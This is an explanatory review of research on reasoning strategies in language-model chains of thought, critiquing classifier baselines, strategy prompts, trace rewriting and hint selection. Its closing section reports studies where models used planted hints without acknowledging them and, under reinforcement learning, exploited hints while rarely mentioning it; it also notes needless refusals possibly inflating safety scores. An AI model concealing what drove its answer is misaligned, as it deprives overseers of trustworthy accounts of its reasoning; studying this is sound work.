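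That is a fairly strong link, but some of it may come from pooling the benchmarks, since the labels vary so much between them. Suppose the labels for the R1 distilled model's responses depended only on which benchmark the question came from. With 76% of its GPQA-Diamond responses and 37% of its MATH-500 responses labeled "bottom-up", two GPQA-Diamond responses would share a label on this criterion 63% of the time and two MATH-500 responses 53% of the time, but one of each would match only 43% of the time. Questions from the same benchmark also resemble each other more than questions from different ones, so a correlation would appear anyway. Repeating the analysis within each benchmark would show how much of the link remains.

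### The strategy classifiers

Lee and colleagues then trained a classifier for each criterion to read a question and pick one of the criterion's two sides. They trained the classifiers on questions that a model had answered correctly at first and tested them on questions it had got wrong, where a better strategy could help. They later told the models to follow the predicted strategies.

| Method | Reported score |
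|---|---|
| Classifier trained and tested on the same benchmark | 70.3–84.3% |
| Classifier trained on other benchmarks | 66.2–80.1% |
| Asking a language model, with or without examples | Slightly above 50% |

It isn't clear what these scores measure. The team describes them as accuracy in predicting the "optimal" strategy, but a question the model got wrong has no correct response to take that strategy from, and the preprint does not say where the test labels came from. They could be the labels of the wrong responses, in which case the scores measure how well the classifiers predict what a model does. They could also be strategies that led to a correct answer on a later attempt, which would be much closer to what the team wants to know. For the safety benchmarks, the caption mentions the share of safe responses, so those scores may not measure label accuracy.

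### Comparison with a constant guess

Lee and colleagues treat 50% as chance because each criterion has two sides. But most criteria divide the traces unevenly, and someone who always guessed the commoner label would do much better than 50%. The preprint's label frequencies are enough to work out how much better. For the R1 distilled model on GPQA-Diamond, the commoner labels cover 75.8%, 84.8%, 76.3%, 69.7%, 60.1% and 92.4% of responses, an average of 76.5%. The same calculation for every model and benchmark gives:

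| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled model | 77% | 75% | 74% | 75% |
| QwQ | 81% | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| s1.1 | 81% | 78% | 75% | 78% |

Always guessing the same label would therefore score in the middle of the range reported for the classifiers. The preprint does not report this baseline in its main text or appendices. The comparison is only approximate, because the frequencies cover all responses, while the test used only questions that a model had first got wrong, and labels may be distributed differently on those.

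The drop in scores on unfamiliar benchmarks could have the same cause. For the distilled model, always guessing the label that is more common on the other two benchmarks combined would be right about 68% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, 73% on MATH-500 and 75% on MMLU-Redux. Most of the loss on GPQA-Diamond comes from a single criterion, since "bottom-up" is the more common label there and "top-down" is more common on the other two. So a classifier that had learned nothing about individual questions could still lose accuracy on a new benchmark.

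The low score for prompting doesn't show that the classifiers are good. A language model that isn't given the label frequencies has no basis for favouring "iterative" over "immediate", so it can easily do worse than a constant guess. The classifiers' scores of 70 to 84% would be impressive if the test set had equal numbers of both labels, because a constant guess would then score 50%, but the preprint doesn't mention balancing the test set.

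A fairer measure would be balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two sides of a criterion. If 90% of traces are "iterative", always guessing "iterative" gives an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. Reporting balanced accuracy for each criterion would show whether the classifiers use the question.

Randomness in the model's outputs also limits how accurate any classifier can be. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built a set of prediction tasks for reasoning traces, argue that one sample makes a poor label because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If a model works top-down in 70% of its attempts at a question and bottom-up in the rest, nobody can predict a single attempt with more than 70% accuracy. They recommend running the model many times and using the distribution of outcomes as the label. Doing this for the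 six criteria would show whether a score of 75% is poor or close to the best possible.

### Why the usual strategy may not be the best one

Training on correct responses causes a separate problem, even if the classifiers are accurate. Such a classifier learns P(strategy | correct), which is how common each strategy is among correct answers. To choose a strategy, one needs P(correct | strategy), which is how often each strategy succeeds. An invented example shows how different they can be:

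| Strategy | Times used | Correct answers | Share of all correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 87% | 67% |
| B | 10 | 9 | 13% | 90% |

A classifier trained on the 69 correct answers would recommend strategy A, because A produced most of them. But A did so only because the model uses it so often, and strategy B has a higher success rate.

Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other:

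P(correct | strategy) = P(strategy | correct) × P(correct) / P(strategy)

For A this is 0.87 × 0.69 / 0.90 = 0.67, and for B it is 0.13 × 0.69 / 0.10 = 0.90. Dividing by P(strategy) corrects for how often the model uses each strategy. Estimating P(strategy) requires the wrong answers as well as the correct ones. A prediction about an individual question also requires all three numbers on the right-hand side to be specific to that question.

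Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that they predict which strategy a model would use, then apply Bayes' rule to estimate the model's chance of being correct with each strategy. But when they describe the experiment, they mention only classifiers trained on correct responses, and they do not write out the calculation anywhere in the preprint. If they used the classifiers' output directly, they recommended the strategies most common among correct answers rather than those most likely to succeed.

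They calculated P(correct | strategy) for each benchmark as a whole, and found that "broad", "top-down" and "immediate" responses were consistently more likely to be correct. On GPQA-Diamond, only 15% of the distilled model's responses were broad, 24% were top-down and 8% were immediate. The models answer well over half of these questions correctly, so each of these labels must also be in the minority among correct responses. A classifier trained on the correct responses would therefore usually recommend focused, bottom-up and iterative reasoning, which contradicts the P(correct | strategy) results.

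The benchmark-wide figures are also unreliable for rare labels. They are averages of the three models' success rates, so if each model counted equally, s1.1's two "immediate" responses on GPQA-Diamond determined a third of that label's figure.

Bayes' rule still can't separate a strategy's effect from the difficulty of the questions it is used on. A model may choose B mainly for easy questions. If so, B's 90% success rate reflects the questions rather than the strategy, and telling the model to use B on a hard question might not help. The same could be true of "immediate" responses, since a model has less reason to keep refining its understanding of a problem it finds easy.

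### Estimating success by trying each strategy

The direct solution is to assign strategies instead of observing which ones a model chooses. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, define the quantity to estimate as:

U = P(success | x, s, m, π)

Here x is the problem, s is a strategy given to the model as a hint, m is the model, and π is a fixed prompt and set of sampling options. They call this executability, to distinguish it from how often a strategy appears in successful solutions. The model attempts the problem T times with the hint, and the estimate is:

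(1 + number of successes) / (2 + T)

The extra success and failure keep a few attempts from producing extreme estimates. One success in one attempt gives 2/3 instead of 1. In the example above, B would get 10/12, or 83%, and A would get 61/92, or 66%.

Liang and colleagues collected 4,895 competition-level problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. They extracted the strategies and gave them one at a time as hints to Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. The strategies that appeared most often were not reliably the most helpful. In geometry, for example, hints to set up coordinates tended to work better if they came from a model's solution. Hints about similar or congruent triangles worked better if they came from a person's solution, although models used this strategy less themselves. These results on real problems support the distinction in the invented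 example.

Trying every hint on every new problem would take a lot of compute, so the team trained a predictor on the recorded successes and failures. It uses features of the problem and the hint to estimate how likely the hint is to work, and the model receives up to five of the highest-rated hints. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B reached 74.0% with these hints, compared with 68.7% for the best method that chose hints by similarity of meaning and 67.3% without hints. AIME has 30 problems and the team ran each five times, so the lead over the best similarity method is about eight of 150 attempts. Two other models showed a similar advantage, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

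*Plan before Solving* (2025) also starts by comparing how several strategies perform on each problem. It turns the results into a dataset of about 13,000 strategy preferences and trains a model on them to choose a strategy for a new problem. Unlike a classifier trained only on correct responses, this model can learn that a rarely used strategy works better.

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* that models could do far better if they chose the right strategy each time. They tested four strategies on logic puzzles, including a set called TruthQuest, in which some characters always lie, others always tell the truth, and the model has to work out which are which. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 47.2% of the TruthQuest puzzles when not told which strategy to use, and between 45.1% and 49.0% when told to use one of the four. No strategy was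 clearly best, but at least one of them led to the right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles.

The 82.9% overstates that gain because it also reflects having four attempts. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts were independent, four attempts at these success rates would solve 92% of puzzles at least once, even if the choice of strategy made no difference. The actual figure is lower, presumably because some puzzles are hard whatever the strategy. A comparison with four attempts using the same prompt would separate the effect of choosing a strategy from the effect of trying again. On ZebraLogic, a set of more complex puzzles, the potential gain was much smaller, from 27.3% to 37.7% for Phi-4 and from 32.0% to 36.4% for Qwen3-8B.

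### Predicting the answer from a partial trace

Once a trace has begun, researchers can use its opening to predict the answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, give a precise definition of the target. After the first k tokens of a trace, each possible answer a has a probability:

pₖ(a) = P(answer = a | question, first k tokens)

Researchers estimate how likely a model is to reach each final answer from a given point in its chain of thought by having it continue from that point many times and counting the answers. Repeating this at several points shows how the likely answer changes as the chain of thought goes on.

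Suppose 14 of 20 continuations from an early point in a trace give the answer 12, and six give 18. From a later point, six give 12 and 14 give 18. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is the same at both points because the split is 70 to 30 each time, so it doesn't show that the leading answer has changed. The reasoning between the two points has made the model more likely to answer correctly if 18 is correct, and less likely if 12 is.

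Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues distinguish eight such paths, according to when the correct answer is the most likely one:

| When the correct answer leads | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Right | Stable success |
| Not at the start, but at the end | Right | Rescue |
| At the start and end, but not throughout | Right | Detour success |
| Not at the end | Right | Fragile success |
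| Never | Wrong | Never discovered |
| At the start, but not at the end | Wrong | Escape |
| Only in between | Wrong | Failed rescue |
| At the end | Wrong | Stochastic miss |

In tests of 16 open models on four benchmarks, models with similar accuracy could have very different mixtures of these paths. The team also measured how far into each trace one answer's probability reached 80% and stayed above it. About 64% of the variance in this measure was between traces by the same model on the same benchmark. Some of that variance is noise, because each probability is estimated from a limited number of continuations. Still, the model and benchmark leave most of the variance unexplained, so a useful predictor needs information about the question or the trace itself.

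Continuing a trace many times from many points takes a lot of compute, but even a few continuations can be informative. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut a finished trace partway through and have the model write the rest again. Correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones. In most tests across five reasoning models and four benchmarks, how often an answer reappeared was the best predictor of whether it was correct. Using this rate to weight a vote among several attempts reached the highest accuracy of an ordinary majority vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. The method would presumably fail when a model is consistently wrong, as in the "never discovered" path, because the wrong answer would keep reappearing.

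*The Path of Least Resistance* (2026) selects traces by their openings alone. The model writes the first part of several traces, a program clusters them by wording, and the model completes only those in the largest cluster. A majority vote then decides the answer. The method relies on the most common opening being a good one. This resembles choosing strategy A in the invented example, where the vote would still give the correct answer because two-thirds of A's answers were correct. The method saves tokens, but it can discard a better approach that the model rarely starts with.

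### Matching a trace to earlier ones

Instead of generating new continuations, one could look up what happened in earlier traces that began in a similar way. The two lead researchers behind Ivanova and colleagues' prediction tasks had tried this in an earlier study of what they called the global chain of thought, meaning all the traces a model might write for one prompt. They approximated it with 1,000 traces per prompt and turned these into a graph:

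1. A program cuts each trace into chunks, which are usually a sentence or less and contain one idea.
2. An embedding model compares the chunks, and a clustering algorithm groups those with nearly the same meaning, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3".
3. A language model decides whether to merge clusters that are similar but not similar enough for the algorithm.
4. Each cluster becomes a node, and each trace becomes a path from node to node.

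An early version merged any two chunks that were similar enough, so a long series of small changes in meaning could join chunks that had nothing in common. The researchers fixed this by requiring each chunk to be similar to every other chunk in its cluster. The average trace had 316 tokens and passed through 33 nodes, and the graphs took up about 35 times less space than the original traces.

To test whether the graph kept useful information, they cut about 100 traces per prompt at random points and predicted how often the model would go on to reach the right answer. They found the true rate by continuing each opening 150 times. For a prediction, the program converts the opening into nodes and looks for past traces that contain the same nodes in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. Each shared node adds 1 − H to a trace's score, where H is:

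H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of traces through the node that ended correctly. If p is 0.5, H is 1 and the node adds nothing to the score, because knowing that a trace passed through it doesn't help predict the outcome. If p is 0.9, H is 0.47 and the node adds 0.53. Suppose an opening passes through nodes X, Y and Z, and a past trace passes through X, W and Z. They share X and Z, so if p is 0.5 for X and 0.9 for Z, the past trace scores 0.53. The prediction is the share of correct answers among the 20 highest-scoring past traces, weighted so that higher scores count for more.

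The researchers developed the procedure on an AIME problem and tested it on six short puzzles they had written themselves, such as how many holes there are in the two halves of a bagel after a vertical cut. They compared it with several alternatives:

- The graph had the lowest average error.
- Gemini 3 Pro, given the opening and 20 sample traces, did about as well.
- Gemini 3 Pro without sample traces did considerably worse.
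- Versions that compared embeddings directly, without clustering, also did considerably worse.

None of the methods predicted very well. Predicting 50% for every opening was more accurate than both Gemini without sample traces and all the versions without clustering. The versions without clustering mostly predicted between 30% and 50%, so they looked best on uncertain openings and failed on openings that nearly always led to the same result. More examples did not help Gemini. On the one puzzle where the researchers gave it all 1,000 traces, which cost about $280, its error was slightly higher than with 20.

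The openings came from the same 1,000 traces used to build the graph. Unless the researchers excluded it, the trace an opening was cut from would match that opening very closely, and its known outcome would count towards the prediction. The effect was probably small, since the prediction averages 20 traces and the target is the result of 150 new continuations. Testing on traces not used to build the graph would avoid this problem.

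The clusters seem to preserve useful information about where a trace is heading. But they mostly represent individual statements, such as a particular calculation, and each graph works for only one prompt. Lee and colleagues use classifiers to attempt a harder task, making predictions for questions the model may never have seen.

### A coarser graph of strategies

The same researchers also built a graph whose nodes are closer to strategies. They gave Gemini about 100 of the 1,000 traces and asked it to name the main strategies and list words that signal each one. A program then searched every trace for those words and, from each match, applied that strategy's label until words for a different strategy appeared. It ignored switches that lasted less than a couple of sentences. The researchers had first asked a language model to label the traces directly, but found this unreliable.

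One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A model can convert the number to decimal and find the powers of two on either side. Or it can count four binary digits for each base-16 digit, which gives 20, and then drop the leading zero to get 19. Many traces switched between these two strategies several times, often to check the result. A single label for the whole trace, as in the CoT Encyclopedia, would hide these switches.

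The researchers checked the method on problems where they knew what the graph should look like. One was to find the smallest value of x² + y² when x + y = 10. Several methods lead to the same key fact, that x and y must be equal, and the graph showed them converging on it. Another prompt gave the model two possible causes of a software bug, each with its own two follow-up steps, and the graph showed the expected branches. This was an easy test because the prompt listed the branches. More importantly, the researchers didn't use the coarser graph to predict anything, so it is still unknown whether a trace's sequence of strategies predicts its outcome as well as its individual statements do.

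### Predicting when a model will stop

Ivanova and colleagues later tested predictions about behaviour as well as answers. In one task, a method reads part of a trace by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop thinking within the next 100 tokens. Qwen often states its answer and then starts checking again, which makes the stopping point harder to predict. In one example, it checked its answer to a problem about ice-cream flavours 13 times without changing it.

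The team continued each partial trace 50 times and kept only the clear cases. A trace counted as about to stop if at least 45 continuations ended their reasoning after 20 to 60 tokens, and as not about to stop if at least 45 ran for more than 200 tokens. The test set had equal numbers of both kinds. The team also balanced the two kinds by length, because longer traces are more likely to be near their end.

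GPT-5.2 did poorly when it read the traces and gave a yes-or-no prediction. It predicted that the model would stop in at least 97% of cases, but the true rate was 50%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, as did probes on the model's activations, even when they were trained on other kinds of question and tested on maths puzzles. Ivanova and colleagues caution that a different prompt or model might do better. But the classifier's success means that the text contained a usable signal that GPT-5.2 failed to use. So a judge model's failure to predict a behaviour from a trace is weak evidence that the trace contains no sign of it.

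## Steering by instructions and by rewriting the trace

A predicted strategy is useful only if someone can get the model to follow it. Merging weights changes how a model reasons on every question. The simplest way to change its approach to a single question is to name the strategy in the prompt. Another way is to rewrite the trace after the model finishes it, then have the model answer again.

### Naming the strategies in the prompt

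Lee and colleagues wrote prompts that specify one side of each of their six criteria. In the example they print, they ask for top-down, broad, inductive, sequential, hypothesis-driven and immediate reasoning, with a short paragraph on each. For "immediate", they tell the model to settle what the problem means at the start and to avoid backtracking unless it has to. The prompt ends with a reminder that the whole solution must follow these strategies, followed by the question.

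Some of these instructions conflict. "Broad" means exploring many possibilities, while "sequential" means pursuing only one, and "top-down" and "inductive" reasoning proceed in opposite directions. A model could follow some of the instructions in turn, by surveying the options first and then pursuing one, but it could hardly follow all six throughout. Because the prompt sets all six criteria together, readers also can't tell from the results which instruction made a difference.

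The team gave the models a second attempt at questions they had failed, meaning wrong answers on the three problem-solving benchmarks and unsafe responses on the two safety benchmarks. They compared five conditions. The "best" and "poor" strategies came from each label's success rate on the benchmark as a whole, and classifiers chose the predicted ones. Each range runs from the benchmark with the lowest rate to the one with the highest:

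| Instructions on the second attempt | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1–46.7% |
| Poor strategies | 11.5–37.8% |
| Random strategies | 12.5–46.8% |
| Best strategies for the benchmark | 14.3–64.2% |
| Strategies predicted for each question | 17.5–68.5% |

Prompting with random strategies did about as well as giving no instructions, so merely mentioning strategies in the prompt doesn't seem to help. This control suggests that the gains from the best strategies didn't come just from the longer prompt.

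Adding the corrected responses to those that were right or safe the first time gives the overall scores:

| Benchmark | No instructions | Best for the benchmark | Predicted per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (correct) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 81.0% |
| XSTest (safe) | 91.1% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| WildGuard (safe) | 89.1% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

The scores in the "no instructions" column probably include the second attempt. If they were first-attempt scores, the published gains would mean that the predicted strategies corrected at most 58% of failures on any benchmark, but the highest reported rate is 68.5%. The 8.3-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is therefore probably a gain over trying again without instructions.

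Choosing strategies for each question added only 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond. If the scores are averages over the three models, the gain is about 11 of 594 responses. Lee and colleagues report no margins of error, but the predicted strategies did best on all five benchmarks, so chance is a less likely explanation.

The predicted strategies did best and the "poor" ones did badly, which is still puzzling. Classifiers trained on correct responses should mostly predict the strategies common on GPQA-Diamond, and those are presumably the ones in the "poor" prompt. Either the classifiers selected strategies in a way the preprint doesn't describe, or something other than the strategies produced part of the gain.

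Lee and colleagues measured the safety gains with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A refusal will usually count as safe, so a higher score on XSTest could partly reflect the needless refusals that the benchmark is meant to expose. They don't report how often the steered models refused.

### What happens to the right answers?

To isolate the effect of the instructions, Lee and colleagues retried only responses they knew had failed. A second attempt therefore could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

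Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Researchers retry the other 30 with strategy instructions, and the model gets 9 of them right, which brings the score to 79. Someone using the model has no answer key, so they would have to give the instructions with all 100 questions. The score then depends on how many of the 70 right answers turn wrong:

| Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Final score | Change |
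|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 79 | +9 |
| 3 | 9 | 76 | +6 |
| 6 | 9 | 73 | +3 |
| 9 | 9 | 70 | 0 |
| 12 | 9 | 67 | −3 |

If the instructions spoil 9 of the 70 right answers, or 13%, the whole gain disappears.

Some answers change on a retry even without instructions, because the models generate text partly at random. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and an uninstructed retry corrects 3 of the 30 wrong answers. Retrying all 100 questions would also turn about 3 right answers wrong, since the model's average score stays at 70. Retrying only the failures leaves out those losses and raises the score to 73, although the model hasn't improved.

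The comparison with an uninstructed retry solves only part of this problem. In the example, it gives the instructions a benefit of 79 − 73 = 6 points. That is correct only if the instructions also turn 3 right answers into wrong ones, as an ordinary retry would. The true gain is smaller if they turn more right answers wrong, which is plausible when the prompt calls for strategies the model rarely uses. The design also favours any prompt that makes the model change its answers often, whether or not the new strategy is better.

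Retrying only failures can make sense when people can detect them without an answer key. A programmer can run tests on a model's code, and a company can check responses with Llama Guard before showing them to users. The objection is therefore weaker for the safety results, but if the same classifier selects and grades responses, any response it wrongly labels safe would count as a success.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) avoids the problem by testing prompts on every question. The prompts told a chemistry model to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more. The researchers ran each prompt on the same 5,000 reactions, with eight attempts per reaction, and compared the results with new attempts without the prompt. They repeated this at three stages of the model's training, when its accuracy without a prompt was 29.0%, 38.8%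 and 41.3%.

None of the nine combinations of prompt and stage significantly improved accuracy. Six significantly lowered it, and four of these remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The effects were small, at most 1.03 points. The study covers only one specialised model, and the prompts were mainly meant to change how long it reasons, so it doesn't refute Lee and colleagues' results. But it shows that moving a model away from the habits it learned in training can reduce its accuracy.

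### Do models follow instructions about their reasoning?

Lee and colleagues say in the abstract of the ICLR version that their method turns reasoning into "a controllable asset". Better answers alone don't show control, since the model could have ignored the strategies and improved for another reason. The preprint does not report whether the instructed strategies appeared in the new traces. The team could have checked this easily, because GPT-4o had already labelled thousands of traces with the same six rubrics. They acknowledge that the method depends on a model's ability to follow stylistic instructions.

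Chen and colleagues had considered a similar intervention with the habits that LOT found. As a minimum check, they asked models to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." and then solve a GPQA question. A trace passed if the sentence appeared within the first 100 words. Almost every model failed on most of the 198 questions:

- Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, were the best, and they passed only slightly more than half the time.
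- Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of its responses, but usually at the end of its reasoning.
- Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the final answer instead.
- Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it anywhere.

The sentence has nothing to do with the question, so the team also tried one about checking the problem before solving it, but the failures persisted. How often the models followed the instruction also varied by subject. Magistral-Small followed it more often on programming questions than on maths, while Qwen3-8B followed it more often on maths.

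Other instructions about reasoning have had similar results. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models, including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, with instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning. The best model complied in fewer than 25% of its traces. In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models also rarely follow instructions about their reasoning.

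The models in *ReasonIF* followed instructions even less often on harder problems. This matters for the CoT Encyclopedia because the questions a model has already failed are likely to be hard.

However, following a strategy may be easier than following a rule about exact wording. A model can work top-down in many ways, and starting a trace with a plan is more usual than including an irrelevant sentence. The low scores are therefore a reason to check whether models follow strategy prompts, but they don't prove that models ignore them.

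Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested instructions that are closer to strategies. A model has to find out which of 20 mechanisms explains a chemical reaction. In each of five rounds it chooses the starting concentrations for an experiment, and a program simulates the experiment and reports how well each mechanism fits the data so far. The standard prompt sets only general goals, such as keeping plausible hypotheses in play and choosing informative experiments. A second prompt spells out four steps:

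1. Update the list of plausible mechanisms using the latest results.
2. Work out how the remaining mechanisms differ.
3. Design an experiment that would expose the difference.
4. Predict what each mechanism implies for the outcome.

The team compared 1,078 pairs of traces from nine models, each pair containing one trace from each prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave every step a score from 0 to 2. Predictions scored higher with the detailed prompt, but the team could not establish that the models identified the right mechanism more often.

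So an instruction can change the reasoning a model writes without clearly improving its answers. Even the change in reasoning is somewhat uncertain, because the judges may give extra credit to text that repeats the wording of the four steps. The team compared the judges' scores with those of human experts only on traces from the standard prompt, so the comparison could not have revealed this.

A good strategy can also look weak because the model often doesn't follow the instruction to use it. Suppose a strategy corrects 50% of failures when a model uses it, and the model's usual approach corrects 10%. If the model follows the instruction in only a quarter of its traces, it corrects 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20% of failures. The strategy appears to add 10 percentage points, although it adds 40 when the model uses it. Labelling the new traces would help to distinguish a poor strategy from an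 instruction the model didn't follow.

### Rewriting a finished trace

Because the models disobeyed instructions about their reasoning, Chen and colleagues changed the reasoning afterwards. They worked with four small Qwen3 models, which can also answer without a chain of thought. In that mode, editing a text is an ordinary task, and the model does not have to control its reasoning while it is solving the problem. The procedure has four steps:

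1. The model summarises its original trace paragraph by paragraph, which produces a numbered list of steps.
2. It adds or removes steps according to a list of habits to adopt and habits to avoid.
3. It expands each step into a full paragraph, with the question and the paragraphs it has already expanded as context.
4. It receives the new text as its own reasoning and gives a final answer.

The summary is necessary because some traces have more than 20,000 tokens. The Qwen3 models can handle only 32,000 at once, which leaves too little room to read such a trace and write a new version.

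The team chose the habits using the odds ratios it had calculated for each model on GPQA. It listed habits with a ratio above 1 as ones to adopt and those with a ratio below 1 as ones to avoid. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, checking that a method suits the problem was associated with correct answers, while going over the same information again and applying scientific principles inconsistently were associated with wrong ones. An edit to a summary might therefore add a step that tests whether a formula applies and remove two steps that repeat an earlier result.

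Chen and colleagues describe this as aligning the smaller models with the largest one, Qwen3-32B. That is only approximately true, because the editing instructions depended on the odds ratios, not directly on Qwen3-32B's behavior. The two usually match, but not for "visualizing" molecules.

Rewriting raised average GPQA accuracy over ten runs by 3.3 to 5.7 percentage points for the models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the full set of 198 questions, that would be about 7 to 11 more correct answers. A later version of the paper, *Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM*, repeats these figures.

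Summarising and expanding a trace could affect the answer even without any edits, so Chen and colleagues also expanded the unedited summaries as a control. The edited summaries did significantly better. The control matters most for Qwen3-1.7B, the only model that rewriting did not help. Its accuracy fell sharply after the summary, and the edits recovered only part of the loss. They suggest that the model's weakness at following instructions may explain this.

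The researchers conclude that some of the habits partly cause the difference in accuracy between models. The experiment supports this better than the odds ratios alone, because the researchers changed the habits instead of observing which ones a model used. But editing also lets the model correct a mistake in the summary and reach a different answer, whatever habits the list contains. The researchers also tell the model in the instructions that the aim is to improve the chance of a correct answer.

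A control with random habits, like the random strategies in the CoT Encyclopedia experiment, would separate these effects. If edits based on random habits raised accuracy just as much, the benefit would come from revision in general. It is also unclear whether the edits would help on other benchmarks, since the team used the same benchmark to choose the habits and measure the gain.

Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to produce a summary, an edited summary and a second full trace. Inserting text while the model is still reasoning, as in *Thought Editing*, takes less.

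### Which strategies work as hints?

A model can follow an instruction and still fail because it can't carry out the strategy. Liang and colleagues study this with their measure of executability, the chance that a model solves a problem when it receives a particular strategy as a hint. Despite its name, the measure counts correct answers whether or not the model used the strategy, so a low value can mean that the model ignored the hint, used it badly, or used it well on a problem where the strategy doesn't help.

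Their hints are much more specific than "top-down" or "broad". A language model extracted three to five hints from each solution, and its instructions included examples such as using inclusion–exclusion to count overlapping cases. The team then sorted the hints into 30 types, including case analysis, modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. To measure executability, they tested each hint on its own, normally with three attempts. When they repeated some of the tests with 20 attempts, the verdict on whether a hint works changed in 7.1% of cases, so three attempts give a usable but noisy estimate.

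How well a hint worked depended on whether it came from a person's solution or a model's. People's solutions used more symmetry, angle relations and added points or lines, while models' solutions used more algebra and coordinates. Hints to split a problem into cases often worked better when taken from a model's solution, and hints to use prime factors worked better when taken from a person's.

Liang and colleagues suggest that hints from people help when a problem becomes easy once the solver sees it the right way, and that hints from models help when the work consists of many explicit steps. Their analysis of Qwen3-14B's errors fits this explanation. Hints from people mainly reduced failures to find the right overall structure, and hints from models mainly reduced algebra mistakes.

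For the main test, the team compared several kinds of hints on three sets of problems. One was a held-out part of their own collection, and another was MathArena Apex, a set that even strong models mostly fail. In the last column, their predictor chose the hints. The hints came from other problems that people or models had already solved. The figures are Qwen3-14B's accuracy, averaged over five runs:

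| Problems | No hints | Hints from people | Hints from models | Selected hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems | 67.4% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| MathArena Apex | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12.7% | 14.7% |

These scores include questions the model answered correctly without hints, so the gains of 2.8 to 4.0 points already subtract any answers that the hints turned from right to wrong. The gains are therefore better evidence that advice in the prompt can raise accuracy than the CoT Encyclopedia's retries are. A longer prompt alone doesn't explain them, because the model scored 67.6%, 70.3% and 11.4% when it received a worked example instead of hints, close to its results without help.

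Search can do slightly better but takes more tokens. In Tree-of-Thoughts, a model proposes several ways to continue, rates them and develops the most promising one. With this method, Qwen3-14B reached 75.0% on AIME 2025 and 15.9% on Apex, but it wrote about 35,700 tokens per problem, averaged over the three sets. It wrote about 14,100 with the selected hints and about 16,300 with neither.

The experiment is less informative about strategies as the CoT Encyclopedia defines them. Unlike an instruction to reason "broadly", a hint to use inclusion–exclusion contains a mathematical idea that the model might not have produced on its own. Part of the gain may come from that idea rather than from a change in how the model reasons.

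The best hints also depend partly on the model. The team ranked strategies by executability for several models and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.84 between models in the same series and 0.76 between models in different series. For example, hints to look for geometric invariants, properties that stay the same when a figure changes, had an executability of 0.72 in the GPT series and 0.58 in the Qwen series.

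How often a strategy appears in solutions is still a poor guide to its value as a hint, even for stronger models, although the gap is smaller for them. With both quantities on a common scale, the average difference between them was 0.238 for the distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.173 for GPT-5.1.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Liang and colleagues checked whether the suggested strategies appeared in the solutions. They sampled 100 problems and had three models solve each one with the selected hints. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the model had applied each hint correctly in each solution. Models applied more of the hints in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, and were much more likely to have applied at least one. The team takes this as evidence that the hints work because models use them.

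The check is partly circular, though. GPT-5.1 could count a hint only if it contributed to a valid solution, so a model that followed a hint but got the answer wrong would often receive no credit. The team also didn't look for the same strategies in solutions written without hints. A model will often use modular arithmetic on a problem about remainders even without a hint. Comparing solutions with and without hints would show how often a hint changes the model's approach.

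## Whether the written strategy is the one that produces the answer

When GPT-4o labels a trace "backward", it describes the text. Anyone who uses that label to explain the answer, or to choose a strategy for the next attempt, also assumes that working backwards led the model to the answer. This assumption can be wrong because the trace may omit what led to the answer or include steps that had no effect on it.

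Both could happen with the Countdown trace from the first section. If the prompt had contained the solution and the model had copied it, the trace could look exactly the same, and "backward chaining" would describe a search that had no effect on the answer. The check at the end only repeats a calculation that was already right, so the model would probably have given the same answer without it.

### Influences that the trace omits

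Researchers can detect an omission from a trace only if they know from another source what influenced the answer, so they usually plant the influence themselves. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added six kinds of hint, such as an answer hidden in metadata, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. It then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint in cases where the hint had changed the model's answer.

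*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

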